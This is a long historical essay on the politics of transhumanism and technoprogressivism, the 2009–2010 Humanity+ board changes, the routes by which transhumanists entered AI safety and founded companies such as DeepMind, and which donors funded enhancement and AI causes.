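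Defenders can answer that courts already work with words like "reasonable" and "cruel", which acquire a meaning case by case. Fukuyama asked for something similar in 2002, when he called for new institutions to distinguish good uses of biotechnology from bad ones. The answer is fair, but judges have almost no cases on what is fitting for human beings living alongside machines, whereas they have centuries of cases on what is reasonable.

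People can object to the gravest dangers, such as extinction, without a theory of human nature. Such a theory matters more when an AI product is safe, legal and popular. The citizens in Huxley's Brave New World were healthy and content, and a regulator who looked only for injury or lack of consent would have approved everything there. A regulator who also asked what people were losing would at least have opened an inquiry, but would still have needed evidence about harm and some agreement on whose idea of a good life should count before deciding what to prohibit.

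## The technoprogressive account of a left wing that lost its organisation

Technoprogressives wanted many of the technologies that Kass and Fukuyama feared. Hughes says left-wingers like them outnumbered libertarians among transhumanists in the 2000s. He attributes the movement's libertarian image more to rich donors and a struggle over one organisation's board than to most members' beliefs. If he is right, a sizeable left once wanted advanced technology under public control but lost its organisation before AI became a mass political issue.

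In his lecture discussing the Schiavo case, Hughes also said that transhumanist ideas had belonged to the left until More and Vita-More joined them to libertarianism. In *Transhumanist politics, 1700 to the near future*, Hughes (2009) cites J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal, Marxist scientists who expected a technocratic state to improve human beings through genetic engineering and machine parts. He argues that revulsion at eugenics turned the left against such projects after the Second World War, and that environmentalism and the anti-military New Left deepened its distrust. Free-market enthusiasts therefore had little competition when the movement took shape in California.

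This history explains much of the libertarian image, even leaving aside donors and board members. In 2002 Hughes himself called much transhumanist politics a product of "elitist, male, American libertarianism", so the board election in 2009 can't have created that image, though it could have revived it.

### The surveys of 2003, 2005 and 2007

The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members three times. In January 2006, Hughes used the results of the first two surveys to answer critics who had called the association socialist (Hughes 2006, *Politics of the WTA*). Respondents chose among 21 descriptions of their politics, which the table groups as Hughes did.

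| Politics | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Socialists, including left anarchists and communists | 14% | 17% |
| Progressives, including Greens, social democrats and US-style liberals | 21% | 21% |
| Libertarians, including "European liberals" (6% and 7%) | 23% | 22% |
| Conservatives | 4% | 2% |
| Moderates | 7% | 8% |
| "Upwingers" and advocates of a future political system | 8% | 10% |
| Other | 9% | 7% |
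| Not political | 15% | 12% |

Socialists and progressives together made up 35% of respondents in 2003 and 38% in 2005. Hughes later wrote that across the three surveys the left outnumbered libertarians and conservatives combined by two to one. By his own grouping, the ratio was 1.3 to one in 2003 and 1.6 to one in 2005. It rises to 1.7 and 2.2 without the European liberals, who favour free markets but usually accept a welfare state. The 2007 survey may have leaned further left, since Hughes's 2009 essay put the left at roughly 40% to 50% and the economic right at a quarter. Those figures give a ratio of two to one only at the top of the left's range.

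Attitudes to the state may matter more for AI policy than attitudes to capitalism. Libertarian socialists and left anarchists made up 9% of respondents in 2003 and 10% in 2005. Counting them with the free-market libertarians instead of the left, again excluding the European liberals, makes the two sides almost even. Each side had 26% in 2003, and in 2005 the remaining left had 28% and the libertarians 25%. Many of the left-wingers in Hughes's total might have opposed a strong AI regulator.

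Hughes had used the same table in 2006 to make nearly the opposite point, that socialists were fewer than libertarians and that the whole left made up less than 40%. The figures support his more modest claim that the association was politically mixed. The left was the largest bloc, but "libertarian" was the most popular conventional label in both years.

The results also depend on who replied. Reynolds (2008) reports in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* that the association had about 5,000 members and that 90% of respondents to the 2007 survey were men. Reynolds, who wrote for the Center for Genetics and Society, was more surprised that almost a third expected new technologies to cause an abrupt, cataclysmic change worldwide by 2040. Only 46% thought humans and posthumans could live together in one society. Reynolds took this to mean that most members foresaw serious conflict, though some of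 the other 54% may have been unsure.

Polls of neighbouring groups gave very different results, and each mostly reflected the audience that saw it. The 2002 poll of the Extropians' list found a libertarian and anarchist majority. Hughes reports that 16% of the association's respondents called themselves technoprogressive in 2007. When his think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), polled its own readers in 2013, 48% did, but the poll drew little more than 400 volunteers, who could choose several labels. *Transhumanists* (Pellissier 2012) reports on a separate online poll with 818 replies, which found no political majority and a large contingent of libertarians and anarchists.

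### The board contest

Hughes wrote in 2012 that libertarians and Singularitarians had campaigned in 2009 to take over the association's board. He said they pushed out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman and a leader of the movement to found self-governing communities at sea. By his account, Peter Thiel's philanthropy then helped them come to dominate organised transhumanism.

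The association was renaming itself Humanity+ at the time. *January 2009 Humanity+ (WTA) Board Elections* (2008), a notice from the Mormon Transhumanist Association, an affiliate whose voting members could take part, gives the election rules. Only people who paid dues could vote, so a small organised group could have won even if most of the 5,000 members disagreed with it. The five candidates with the most votes would serve for two years, and the runners-up would fill one-year vacancies.

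Friedman did win a seat, but only for one year, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009). Four of the eight winners (George Dvorsky, Ben Goertzel, Mike LaTorra and Mike Treder) were also affiliated with the IEET. Affiliation is a rough guide to politics, since Goertzel was a former Extropian, but the election was hardly a purge. Hughes and Bostrom also stayed on the board.

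Hughes did not sound defeated in 2009. His essay on transhumanist politics described the "declining influence of the anti-statist right within transhumanism". Dale Carrico quoted that line in February, in Amor Mundi's *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009), and Hughes left it unchanged when the IEET posted the essay in April. In August, Hughes, still the board's secretary, announced that Humanity+ was "thrilled" to have Alex Lightman, a technology entrepreneur, as executive director. Clement (2009) forwarded the press release to the Extropians' list in *Alex Lightman Appointed Executive Director of Humanity+*. The press release is weaker evidence of Hughes's outlook than the essay, because board secretaries don't usually use announcements to admit defeat.

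The larger change came in January 2010, a year after the election, when the IEET (2010) reported that Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky and Treder were "stepping down" and that Goertzel would chair the board. Dvorsky was leaving halfway through the two-year term he had won, which looks more like a choice to leave than being voted out, although people also resign when they have lost control. One reader called the change a formal "divorce" between the two organisations, and another thanked Hughes for putting up with "all those rightists".

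The candidates for the vacant seats included Michael Vassar, president of the Singularity Institute, and Vita-More, a former president of the Extropy Institute. In the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010), most candidates wrote about recruitment, publicity and their own careers, and few mentioned economics. Vassar ran on having enlarged the Singularity Summit, his institute's conference. Vita-More described her politics as "a focus on problem-solving". She and Goertzel received the most votes in the 2012 election, according to IEET's *Vita-More and Goertzel re-elected to Humanity Plus Board* (2012). She had long-standing ties to the organisation, as she and More had been honorary vice-chairs in 2006.

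Neither Friedman nor Vassar seems to have answered Hughes in public, but a life-extension blogger came close to giving the other side's view. Fight Aging!'s *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009) complained that Humanity+ had become preoccupied with "policy, government, control" and said too little about progress. A later post, *Humanity+ Board Elections Open*, welcomed a board that was "very different nowadays and perhaps more energetic". The blogger thought bolder people had replaced timid ones. Hughes's 2009 essay describes a similar tension between members who wanted to make transhumanism less threatening and those who wanted to keep its radical ambitions.

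Hughes had also started to withdraw well before the contest. He resigned as the association's executive director in November 2006, mainly to put more work into the IEET, according to *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006). He and Bostrom had set up the IEET two years earlier. Singularitarians and former Extropians gained influence at Humanity+ after 2009, but technoprogressives gave up some of that influence voluntarily. The evidence for an organised campaign comes mainly from Hughes himself.

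### The institute's programme for AI

Hughes still runs the IEET, and he has extended his old argument about enhancement to AI. In IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, written after the 2024 US election, he argues that language models depend on the collective labour of billions of people, who therefore deserve a say in how the models work and a share of the profits. He considers the European Union's AI rules a good start, but would also experiment with public ownership of the most powerful models or treat them as public utilities, as governments often do with water and electricity suppliers.

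The programme also includes a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which would start small and grow as machines replace workers. Hughes expects stronger labour rights to hasten automation, which would make the payment more necessary. He wants public money and faster approval for therapies that slow or reverse ageing, and universal health care to distribute them. Birth rates are falling, and he argues that healthier old people would burden the welfare state less. He lists artificial general intelligence among the large projects that governments could speed up, alongside space exploration and the Green New Deal.

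By May 2026 the IEET (2026) was also promoting "universal basic compute", which would guarantee everyone access to computing power. In its newsletter it named three politicians whose proposals it considered technoprogressive, including California congressman Ro Khanna, and discussed sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). In a talk that week, Hughes argued that biased algorithms are easier to correct than biased institutions, so the left should try to govern algorithms democratically instead of keeping them out of government.

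On safety, technoprogressives differ from Yudkowsky mainly over how fast they expect the danger to arrive. In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes (2013) wrote that people overestimate the chance of a "hard take-off", in which an AI improves itself so fast that nobody can respond. He expected a series of smaller shocks, which democracies could manage through regulation. The programme depends heavily on that forecast, because no parliament could create a public utility in a few weeks.

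Hughes also saw that regulation might require force. He asked whether technoprogressives would support international police action against unsafe AI, given that similar efforts against other weapons had led to the invasion of Iraq. An off-switch for the internet might contain a dangerous AI, but it would also help a government silence its critics. He left both issues open. In its 2025 agenda, the IEET calls for stronger transnational institutions to deal with AI risk but doesn't say what they should do if a country refuses to comply.

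### Why no large camp formed

Lack of money is the simplest explanation. In December 2008 Humanity+ was looking for an unpaid executive director to raise funds, maintain the website and manage a magazine, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Job Opening* (2008). Meanwhile, Thiel was the Singularity Institute's main backer. But the new leaders of Humanity+ did not build a mass movement either. BioEdge (2025) says the media stopped paying attention to transhumanism, and suggests hostility to technology and interest in other causes as reasons. Trade unions and progressive donors could also have paid for a technoprogressive movement if they had wanted one.

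Hughes would say that they didn't want one because the left distrusts technology. The current dispute over data centres gives him some support. The IEET's May newsletter recommended an essay by Holly Buck in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, which urged the left to democratise AI instead of fighting data centre construction. Buck would not have needed to write it if the left already agreed.

Carrico is harder for Hughes to explain. He supported a basic income, publicly funded medical research and regulation of harmful software, yet he called transhumanism a "Robot Cult". In his February 2009 post on Amor Mundi, he wrote that only a "vanishingly small minority" of transhumanists wanted a basic income, whereas an overwhelming majority believed in some form of the Singularity. "Vanishingly small" is probably an exaggeration, since over a third of the association's respondents were on the left.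 But Carrico also argued that nobody has to join such a movement to demand fair access to medicine. He objected to transhumanists much more than to technology, so the left's supposed technophobia can't explain his opposition to the movement.

Some technoprogressives may also have left for effective altruism. That can't have caused the split at Humanity+, because the Centre for Effective Altruism formed only in 2011, but it might explain why the technoprogressives never recovered. In the 2013 survey, every group of IEET readers wanted more work on global catastrophic risks, which Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute already studied. Radical leftists supported singularitarianism more than everyone else did (58% against 45%), so left-wing politics did not keep people away from it. But nobody seems to have counted how many technoprogressives became effective altruists, and Bostrom's career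 alone is poor evidence that many did.

The technoprogressive programme may be the greatest obstacle to organising. In *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?*, Hughes (2017) drew up a test of fourteen statements, and 90% of self-described technoprogressives agreed with at least ten. The statements include support for government health insurance, abortion rights, genetically modified crops and much longer lives, and opposition to a ban on heritable genetic engineering. People who want only the health insurance can join an ordinary left-wing party. In the AI dispute, safety campaigners who want to halt work on superintelligence have little reason to support a public AGI project, and accelerationists reject the regulation and public ownership that technoprogressives want. Trade unions share the IEET's worry about who profits from automation, but they exist to defend people's jobs, and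 in its 2014 declaration the IEET looked forward to freeing everyone from the need to work.

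## People and organisations that moved from transhumanism into AI

By the time Hughes and Bostrom left the board of Humanity+ in January 2010, other transhumanists had been working on AI for a decade. They entered the field mainly through Yudkowsky's mailing lists and institute in the United States, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and a conference where the founders of the AI company DeepMind found their first large investor. Archives and memoirs document all three routes, though many of the memoirists have a stake in how the story is told.

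### From the Extropians' list to LessWrong

In April 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he was starting a mailing list for Singularitarians. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians' list "as much as anything, the original parent" of the new one. He repeated three complaints about the older list: subscribers seldom discussed what to do now, none had the resources to do anything, and too many posts were poor. He would admit people who could offer time, brains, influence or money. Singularitarians already had plenty of brains, so he expected to relax his standards for "any random millionaire" who showed some interest.

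His rules excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a future is desirable in principle. Anyone who wanted to discuss those subjects could go back to the Extropians. The first organised offshoot therefore left out questions that many AI safety researchers now consider central, such as what a superintelligence should value, which Yudkowsky took up later. The same people moved from one list to the next, but their beliefs about AI changed.

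A second mailing list, SL4, followed within a year. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", Yudkowsky's label for the most startling ideas about future technology. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the list's first email to 6 February 2000 and the founding of the Singularity Institute to 27 July. That May, Yudkowsky had rushed out a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", a design document.

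*My Recollection of How This All Got Started* covers the two decades after its writer subscribed to the Extropians' list in the late 1990s. The writer followed Yudkowsky to SL4, spent a lot of time in the group's chat room, read his blog posts and then LessWrong, and moved to Berkeley to share a house with another SL4 veteran. When effective altruism "started to eat AI safety", the writer resisted the effective altruist label for about a year, then accepted it too. The account shows direct continuity between the movements, since one person kept much the same friends and worries while the community's name changed.

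The memoir is less reliable about what people believed. Its writer remembers SL4 subscribers arguing over whether AGI would be safe by default, and Yudkowsky insisting it would be dangerous. Yudkowsky says he did not fully adopt that view until late 2002, so the writer may have combined arguments from several years.

LessWrong also has origins in Oxford, where the Future of Humanity Institute started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, calls the blog a seed of LessWrong. Its main writers were Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated the Singularity with Vinge on the Extropians' list eight years earlier.

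The evidence for descent is very strong here, but it is evidence about founders. Yudkowsky founded or co-founded each body in turn, he named the Extropians' list as a parent at the time, and the Singularity Institute still exists as MIRI. The memoir describes new people emerging once LessWrong opened, though it was written by someone who was busy with other things by then. Many of these new people had probably never subscribed to either list.

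### From the World Transhumanist Association to Oxford

Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 and stayed on the transhumanist association's board for another four years. The institute's early money came from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who had become a futurist. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts that Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin planned to pay for research on the future at Oxford. Martin gave the university more than £70 million, a small part of which funded the institute for its first three years.

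One of the first people Bostrom hired was Anders Sandberg, another Swede and Extropian, who started in January 2006. The two men lodged together in the house of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. The institute then employed a director and three researchers, so at least half of its research staff had come from the Extropians' mailing list.

Enhancement was the Oxford researchers' main subject. The European Union funded the institute's first major project, ENHANCE, from 2006 to 2008, in which they studied ways of improving memory and thinking. Bostrom and Ord published their reversal test in the same period, and Bostrom and Savulescu edited a standard collection on the ethics of enhancement.

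These publications do not prove that the staff cared most about enhancement. Sandberg recalls that they produced the required "deliverables" while protecting time for the questions that really interested them. He also quotes an old online comment that the institute had too little unrestricted money and had to seek academic grants, which forced it into less relevant work. In 1998 Bostrom had published an article on when to expect superintelligence, and in 2002 another on the risk of extinction. Part of the later shift to AI was a return to subjects that academic funders had not wanted to support.

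The shift took about three years. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. By 2010 the enhancement project was winding down. Sandberg says this was because AI and other catastrophic risks looked more urgent, and because academics arguing about enhancement had settled into fixed positions. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference devoted to AI, where Bostrom's draft circulated. The institute hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and the draft became *Superintelligence* in 2014.

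Bostrom and his colleagues continued to work on some transhumanist subjects. In 2014 he and Carl Shulman published a paper on selecting embryos for intelligence. In 2023 the institute helped run a workshop on brain emulation, or uploading, sixteen years after its first. In his closing history, Sandberg still describes the present human condition as neither fixed nor the best possible, and hopes that humanity will develop into "wondrous and desirable posthumanities". In Sandberg's and Bostrom's cases, critics have good evidence that the doctrine continued along with the staff.

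The evidence is thinner for the institute's later years. The institute reached about forty staff shortly before the pandemic. Its largest team worked on AI governance under Allan Dafoe, who arrived in 2017, and left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent centre. Besides Bostrom and Sandberg, the staff included the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who joined in 2011. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names him among the list's notable members. These three known Extropians made up less than a tenth of the staff, compared with at least half in 2006. Others may have belonged to the list without becoming notable, but the share would still have fallen a long way. The university froze hiring in 2020 and closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

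Gleiberman makes a stronger claim about effective altruism, describing its founders as members of an online subculture that formed in the mid-2000s around Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Pearce, Hanson and de Grey. There is some support for this in Toby Ord's case. He wrote "The Reversal Test" with Bostrom five years before the Centre for Effective Altruism existed, and he became a senior researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. But Ord became known in effective altruism for his work on global health. He showed that some health programmes in poor countries do far more good per dollar than others, so a careless choice could waste 99% of the possible benefit. That argument doesn't depend on transhumanist beliefs. Writing one article with Bostrom also doesn't show that Ord belonged to the subculture, and it isn't evidence about his co-founder MacAskill.

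According to Sandberg, effective altruists took their interest in existential risk and the very long future from the institute, and the institute learned from them to choose topics based on where its work would make the most difference. Ord is a direct link between the institute and the movement, but most effective altruists joined for other reasons and adopted Bostrom's arguments later.

### From the Singularity Summit to the AI companies

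Shane Legg is the main personal link between the transhumanists and DeepMind. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel asked his friends to suggest a title for a book about machines with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that Legg, who had worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in 1997.

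Gleiberman also claims that people began to say "AGI" instead of "Singularity" to distance themselves from their fringe origins. That may be why people adopted the term later, but Legg and Goertzel had other reasons for introducing it. Goertzel did think about presentation, because he found his working title, "Real AI", too controversial. But he was choosing between names for a kind of machine, and he never hid his transhumanism.

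Legg may have had a second employer from the same circle. *The Future Is Extropian* (2025) summarises an essay by a former director of the Extropy Institute, writing as Axios, who remembers working with Legg at a2i2, Peter Voss's AI company, between 2001 and 2003. Axios presents Bitcoin, AGI research and the study of existential risk as one Extropian lineage that his own philosophy continues, so he has a reason to overstate how much belongs to it. His recollection of Legg is modest and specific, which makes it more believable than his account of the lineage.

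The Singularity Institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which Peter Thiel funded. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's article in The Economist's magazine 1843, describes the August 2010 summit in San Francisco. Other speakers gave talks with titles such as "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies". Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer from London, gave a drier talk on what AGI researchers could learn from the brain. He argued that they should copy how the brain processes information, such as by replaying the day's experiences during sleep, rather than its wiring. His opening slide contained the first public mention of DeepMind.

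Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited, and according to Hodson, the lecture was a pretext for a minute with Thiel. One review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, says that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced both men to Thiel. Thiel provided £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised in its first round. Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman officially founded the company on 15 November 2010. Two months later, Hassabis spoke at the Oxford institute's first AI conference.

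Yudkowsky thus helped finance the kind of company he now wants governments to stop. By 2010 he had already turned against rushing, but he still hoped that somebody careful would build a safe AI. Hodson reports that Thiel said at the 2009 Summit that his greatest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive. The same small gathering also included people who feared that AGI would come too soon, and the two groups were on good enough terms to make introductions.

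Hassabis himself is a poor example of someone who moved from transhumanism into AI. Another *Book Review* of Mallaby's history quotes its view that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd". He did share the crowd's assumption that a single project would have the best chance of making superintelligence safe, and he imagined elite scientists working on it together in seclusion. Mallaby connects this picture to the Manhattan Project and to the novel *Ender's Game*, in which a gifted child trains on a remote space station to save humanity, so Hassabis could have reached it without reading Bostrom.

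DeepMind's later investors came from a wider circle. Thiel declined to invest more in late 2012 because he found the company too expensive and, surprisingly for that time, too mainstream. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supports work on existential risk, corrected a writer who had listed him among the first backers, explaining in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended with about 1% of the company. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million.

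OpenAI began partly as a reaction to that sale. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, tried to buy it in early 2014 and lost to Google. According to Mallaby, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman later attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, then used what they had heard about the company's plans to help start a rival. Ough notes that Altman, Musk's partner in the new company, had called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Altman thus acknowledged a debt to Bostrom's argument, but this does not establish that he or Musk had any part in the transhumanist movement. Rivalry with Google explains the timing of OpenAI at least as well as Bostrom's book does.

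By the time Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, their links to the transhumanist organisations were indirect, but some of the people involved had direct contact with the Oxford institute. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founders of Anthropic, helped write a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that grew out of a workshop the institute organised. Jan Leike spent time at the institute, helped develop the method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers, led alignment work at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Transhumanists founded the institute, which helped shape his career, but this does not show that he was ever a transhumanist himself.

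### Eleven careers

The table includes people who stayed transhumanists without joining the AI safety movement, and some who entered AI from elsewhere.

| Person | Before 2005 | 2005–2014 | Since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Extropian; co-founded the Singularity Institute | Wrote for Overcoming Bias; founded LessWrong | Campaigns for a ban on superintelligence |
| Nick Bostrom | Extropian; co-founded the World Transhumanist Association | Directed the Future of Humanity Institute; wrote *Superintelligence* | Led the institute until it closed in 2024 |
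| Anders Sandberg | Extropian | Studied enhancement and uploading at the institute | Stayed until the closure; favours several layers of protection against AI |
| Robin Hanson | Extropian; debated Vinge on the Singularity | Research associate of the institute; took over Overcoming Bias | Wrote *The Age of Em*, on an economy of uploaded minds |
| Ben Goertzel | Extropian; employed Legg | Research director at the Singularity Institute; chaired Humanity+ | Works on building AGI through his company SingularityNET |
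| Shane Legg | Worked for Goertzel; suggested the term "AGI" | Co-founded DeepMind | Remained at DeepMind under Google |
| Max More | Founded the Extropy Institute | Honorary vice-chair of the transhumanist association | Opposes a pause; friendly to e/acc |
| James Hughes | Helped lead the transhumanist association | Left its board in 2010; ran the IEET | Wants public control of powerful AI |
| Peter Thiel | No known role | Funded the Singularity Summit; backed DeepMind, then declined to invest again | His venture fund has backed embryo ranking |
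| Toby Ord | No known role | Wrote the reversal test with Bostrom; co-founded effective altruism | Wrote *The Precipice*, on existential risk |
| Jan Leike | No known role | No known role | Moved from the Oxford institute to OpenAI and then Anthropic |

Apart from Yudkowsky, Goertzel changed direction most sharply. *Ben Goertzel* (Lex Fridman Podcast, 2020) introduces him as a former director of research at MIRI. MIRI's leaders now want nobody to build the kind of AI he is trying to build. Hanson stayed close to Yudkowsky for years while disagreeing with him about how suddenly AI would improve. More and Yudkowsky shared a mailing list in 1996 but ended up on opposite sides over whether to pause AI development. A background in transhumanism made these men likely to have strong opinions about superintelligence, but it would have been little help in predicting what those opinions would be.

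### What a list of famous names leaves out

Searching for famous names can easily make a movement look like the source of a field. The Extropians' mailing list also counted among its notable subscribers Julian Assange, who founded WikiLeaks, and the digital currency pioneers Nick Szabo and Hal Finney, so a historian of cryptocurrency could draw up a table as impressive as the one above. Thousands of other people subscribed, and nobody has traced what most of them did next.

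*The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) cites a survey in which 70% of World Transhumanist Association members supported human rights for robots that think and feel like people and pose no threat. This is good evidence that AI mattered to transhumanists in the 2000s, but it does not indicate how many people in AI were transhumanists.

The eleven people in the table would make up about 0.1% of the AI safety authors whom Roytburg and Miller counted. That share understates the influence of people who founded the first institutes and chose whom to hire. But a claim about influence needs evidence of who hired, taught or persuaded the others, which a list of founders does not provide.

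Harris made one of the few systematic counts on a related subject, searching the full text of 270 academic publications on whether AIs and robots deserve moral consideration.

| Search term | Share of publications |
|---|---|
| Animals | 80.0% |
| Singer (mainly the philosopher Peter Singer) | 39.6% |
| "Science fiction" | 37.4% |
| Bostrom | 26.6% |
| Asimov | 26.3% |
| Kurzweil | 18.5% |
| Yudkowsky | 13.0% |
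| Moravec | 10.4% |
| Transhumanism | 5.6% |
| "Effective altruism" | 2.6% |

Bostrom ranks high in Harris's count, level with Isaac Asimov, who invented fictional laws for robots. More than four times as many publications mention Bostrom as mention transhumanism, so most writers who use his work do not discuss the movement he helped to found. Some probably cite him to disagree. Harris left out each person's own publications, which avoids counting self-citations, but he did not check each result by hand, so a few may refer to someone else with the same name.

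Harris's history also shows how several groups can separately arrive at similar ideas about the moral and legal status of machines. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote about the "civil rights of robots" in 1964. The political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig considered the legal status of intelligent machines in 1981, drawing on laws about slaves, children and dangerous animals. Luciano Floridi reached a similar concern in the late 1990s by extending environmental ethics to anything made of information. Harris found that such writers often seemed unaware of one another, and he lists transhumanism and its successors as one of eleven sources of work on the subject. He did find some borrowing, as when the law professor Lawrence Solum cited Moravec and Kurzweil in an influential 1992 article on whether an AI could become a legal person.

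Specialised vocabulary is a further check, because a new phrase is easier to trace than a general worry. Bostrom and his colleagues used "mind crime" for the killing of conscious simulated beings, and others extended it to making them suffer. When Harris searched Google Scholar for the phrase together with Bostrom's name, he found 33 items, at least half of them apparently by writers from the effective altruism community. The term had mostly stayed among people who already knew one another, although people outside that group also discussed the broader question of whether machines could suffer.

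These figures cover research on the rights of machines, not AI safety staff. That neighbouring field had professors of law and philosophy decades before AI safety had any. Using its figures to estimate the transhumanist share of AI safety would probably give too low a number, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote many of AI safety's founding texts.

Surveys of effective altruists cover a more relevant group. Some include a question about how respondents first heard of the movement, with LessWrong among the possible answers, but this records only one step in how they got there. Someone who found effective altruism through LessWrong may have no interest in uploading or life extension, and someone who answers "a friend" may have heard about it from a member of the Extropians' mailing list.

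A study that could settle the matter would start with a random sample of people now working in AI safety, drawn from staff lists and conference papers rather than chosen by fame. A second sample would cover founders, research directors and people who decide on grants, because Gebru and Torres make their claim about leaders. Researchers would also need a comparison group of AI engineers who do not work on safety. Finding that a third of the safety staff had once wanted to live for centuries would mean little if a third of the comparison group had wanted the same.

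Matching names against the archives of the Extropians' list and SL4 would identify the oldest members, but it would miss people who used pseudonyms or read without posting, and nearly everyone young. A researcher aged 28 in 2026 was born in the year Bostrom announced the World Transhumanist Association and could only have been influenced by it second-hand. The study would therefore have to ask people what first persuaded them that AI was dangerous, who gave them their first job or grant in the field, and whether they accepted any transhumanist beliefs before that point or only afterwards.

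The answers would distinguish three possibilities that are hard to tell apart from the famous cases alone. If most leaders had belonged to a transhumanist group, or had trained under a member and shared that person's hopes for a posthuman future, the leadership would have descended from transhumanism, whatever the rest of the staff believed. If most had read *Superintelligence* as working computer scientists and kept only its warnings, the field would have borrowed from transhumanists rather than descended from them. If most had started to worry when they first used a capable language model, as Hinton did, even a complete history of the Extropians' mailing list would explain rather little about why they are in the field.

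## Who paid for enhancement causes and who pays for AI causes

Donations are easier to trace than beliefs because American private foundations must publish their grants each year, charities often thank large donors publicly, and super PACs must by law name their contributors. (A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) A few donors have funded causes in both the enhancement and AI disputes, most notably Peter Thiel and Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Most of the other large donors to AI causes are not known to have funded human enhancement.

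### Thiel's three causes

Thiel made his first fortune from PayPal, which eBay bought in 2002. Over the next decade he supported three projects popular among transhumanists.

Thiel promised the most to the fight against ageing. In September 2006 the Methuselah Foundation, Aubrey de Grey's charity, announced that he had pledged $3.5 million. Of that, $500,000 was an outright gift. The rest was an offer to match other people's donations, so he may have paid less than the full amount.

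The Singularity Institute received less. Thiel offered to match $100,000 of other people's donations in 2006, and MIRI, as the institute was later renamed, credited his foundation with giving about $1.6 million in total. Before Thiel, Brian and Sabine Atkins, who founded the institute with Yudkowsky in 2000, had paid much of its early costs.

In April 2008 Thiel gave $500,000 to start Patri Friedman's Seasteading Institute, which wanted self-governing communities at sea, and he eventually gave more than $1 million in total. Seasteading was more a libertarian cause than an enhancement one, as was Ron Paul's 2012 presidential campaign. Thiel spent about $2.6 million on that campaign through a super PAC, more than he ever gave the Singularity Institute.

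These sums were small for Thiel but large for a movement that had almost no money. Humanity+ was looking for an unpaid executive director in the same year that Thiel funded seasteading. His giving supports part of Hughes's complaint about rich donors, since he funded life extension, AI and libertarian projects while the general transhumanist organisation was short of money.

### Who paid the bioconservatives

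The opponents of enhancement had more conventional backers. The federal government paid for the President's Council on Bioethics. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, which launched The New Atlantis, relied on conservative donors such as the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation. In 2003 the foundation gave Kass one of its first $250,000 prizes.

On the left, the Center for Genetics and Society operated under the Tides Center, which handles administration for progressive projects, and relied on foundation grants. Darnovsky and Cohen agreed about enhancement, but their organisations' donors opposed each other on most other subjects.

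The new pro-human movement has a different patron, the Future of Life Institute. The institute organised the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington in September 2026, where Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Its money came largely from people who made fortunes in technology, and its largest known donor also pays for research on living longer.

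### The main AI safety donors since 2014

Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014. Five months later he promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which was less than a year old. In its first round of grants, the institute gave about $7 million to 37 research projects, with some of the money coming from Open Philanthropy. Many of the recipients were university computer scientists, so Musk's gift made it easier for academics to work on AI safety without joining an organisation that transhumanists had founded.

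Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looked for cheap ways to save lives in poor countries. Its larger AI grants include $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million in 2019 to found Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Moskovitz and Tuna have funded a lot of medical research, but they are not known for supporting enhancement.

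Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, has become one of the field's largest individual donors. He reported funding $51 million in grants in 2024, mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in which several recommenders debate where the money should go. Most of the money went to work on AI and other existential risks.

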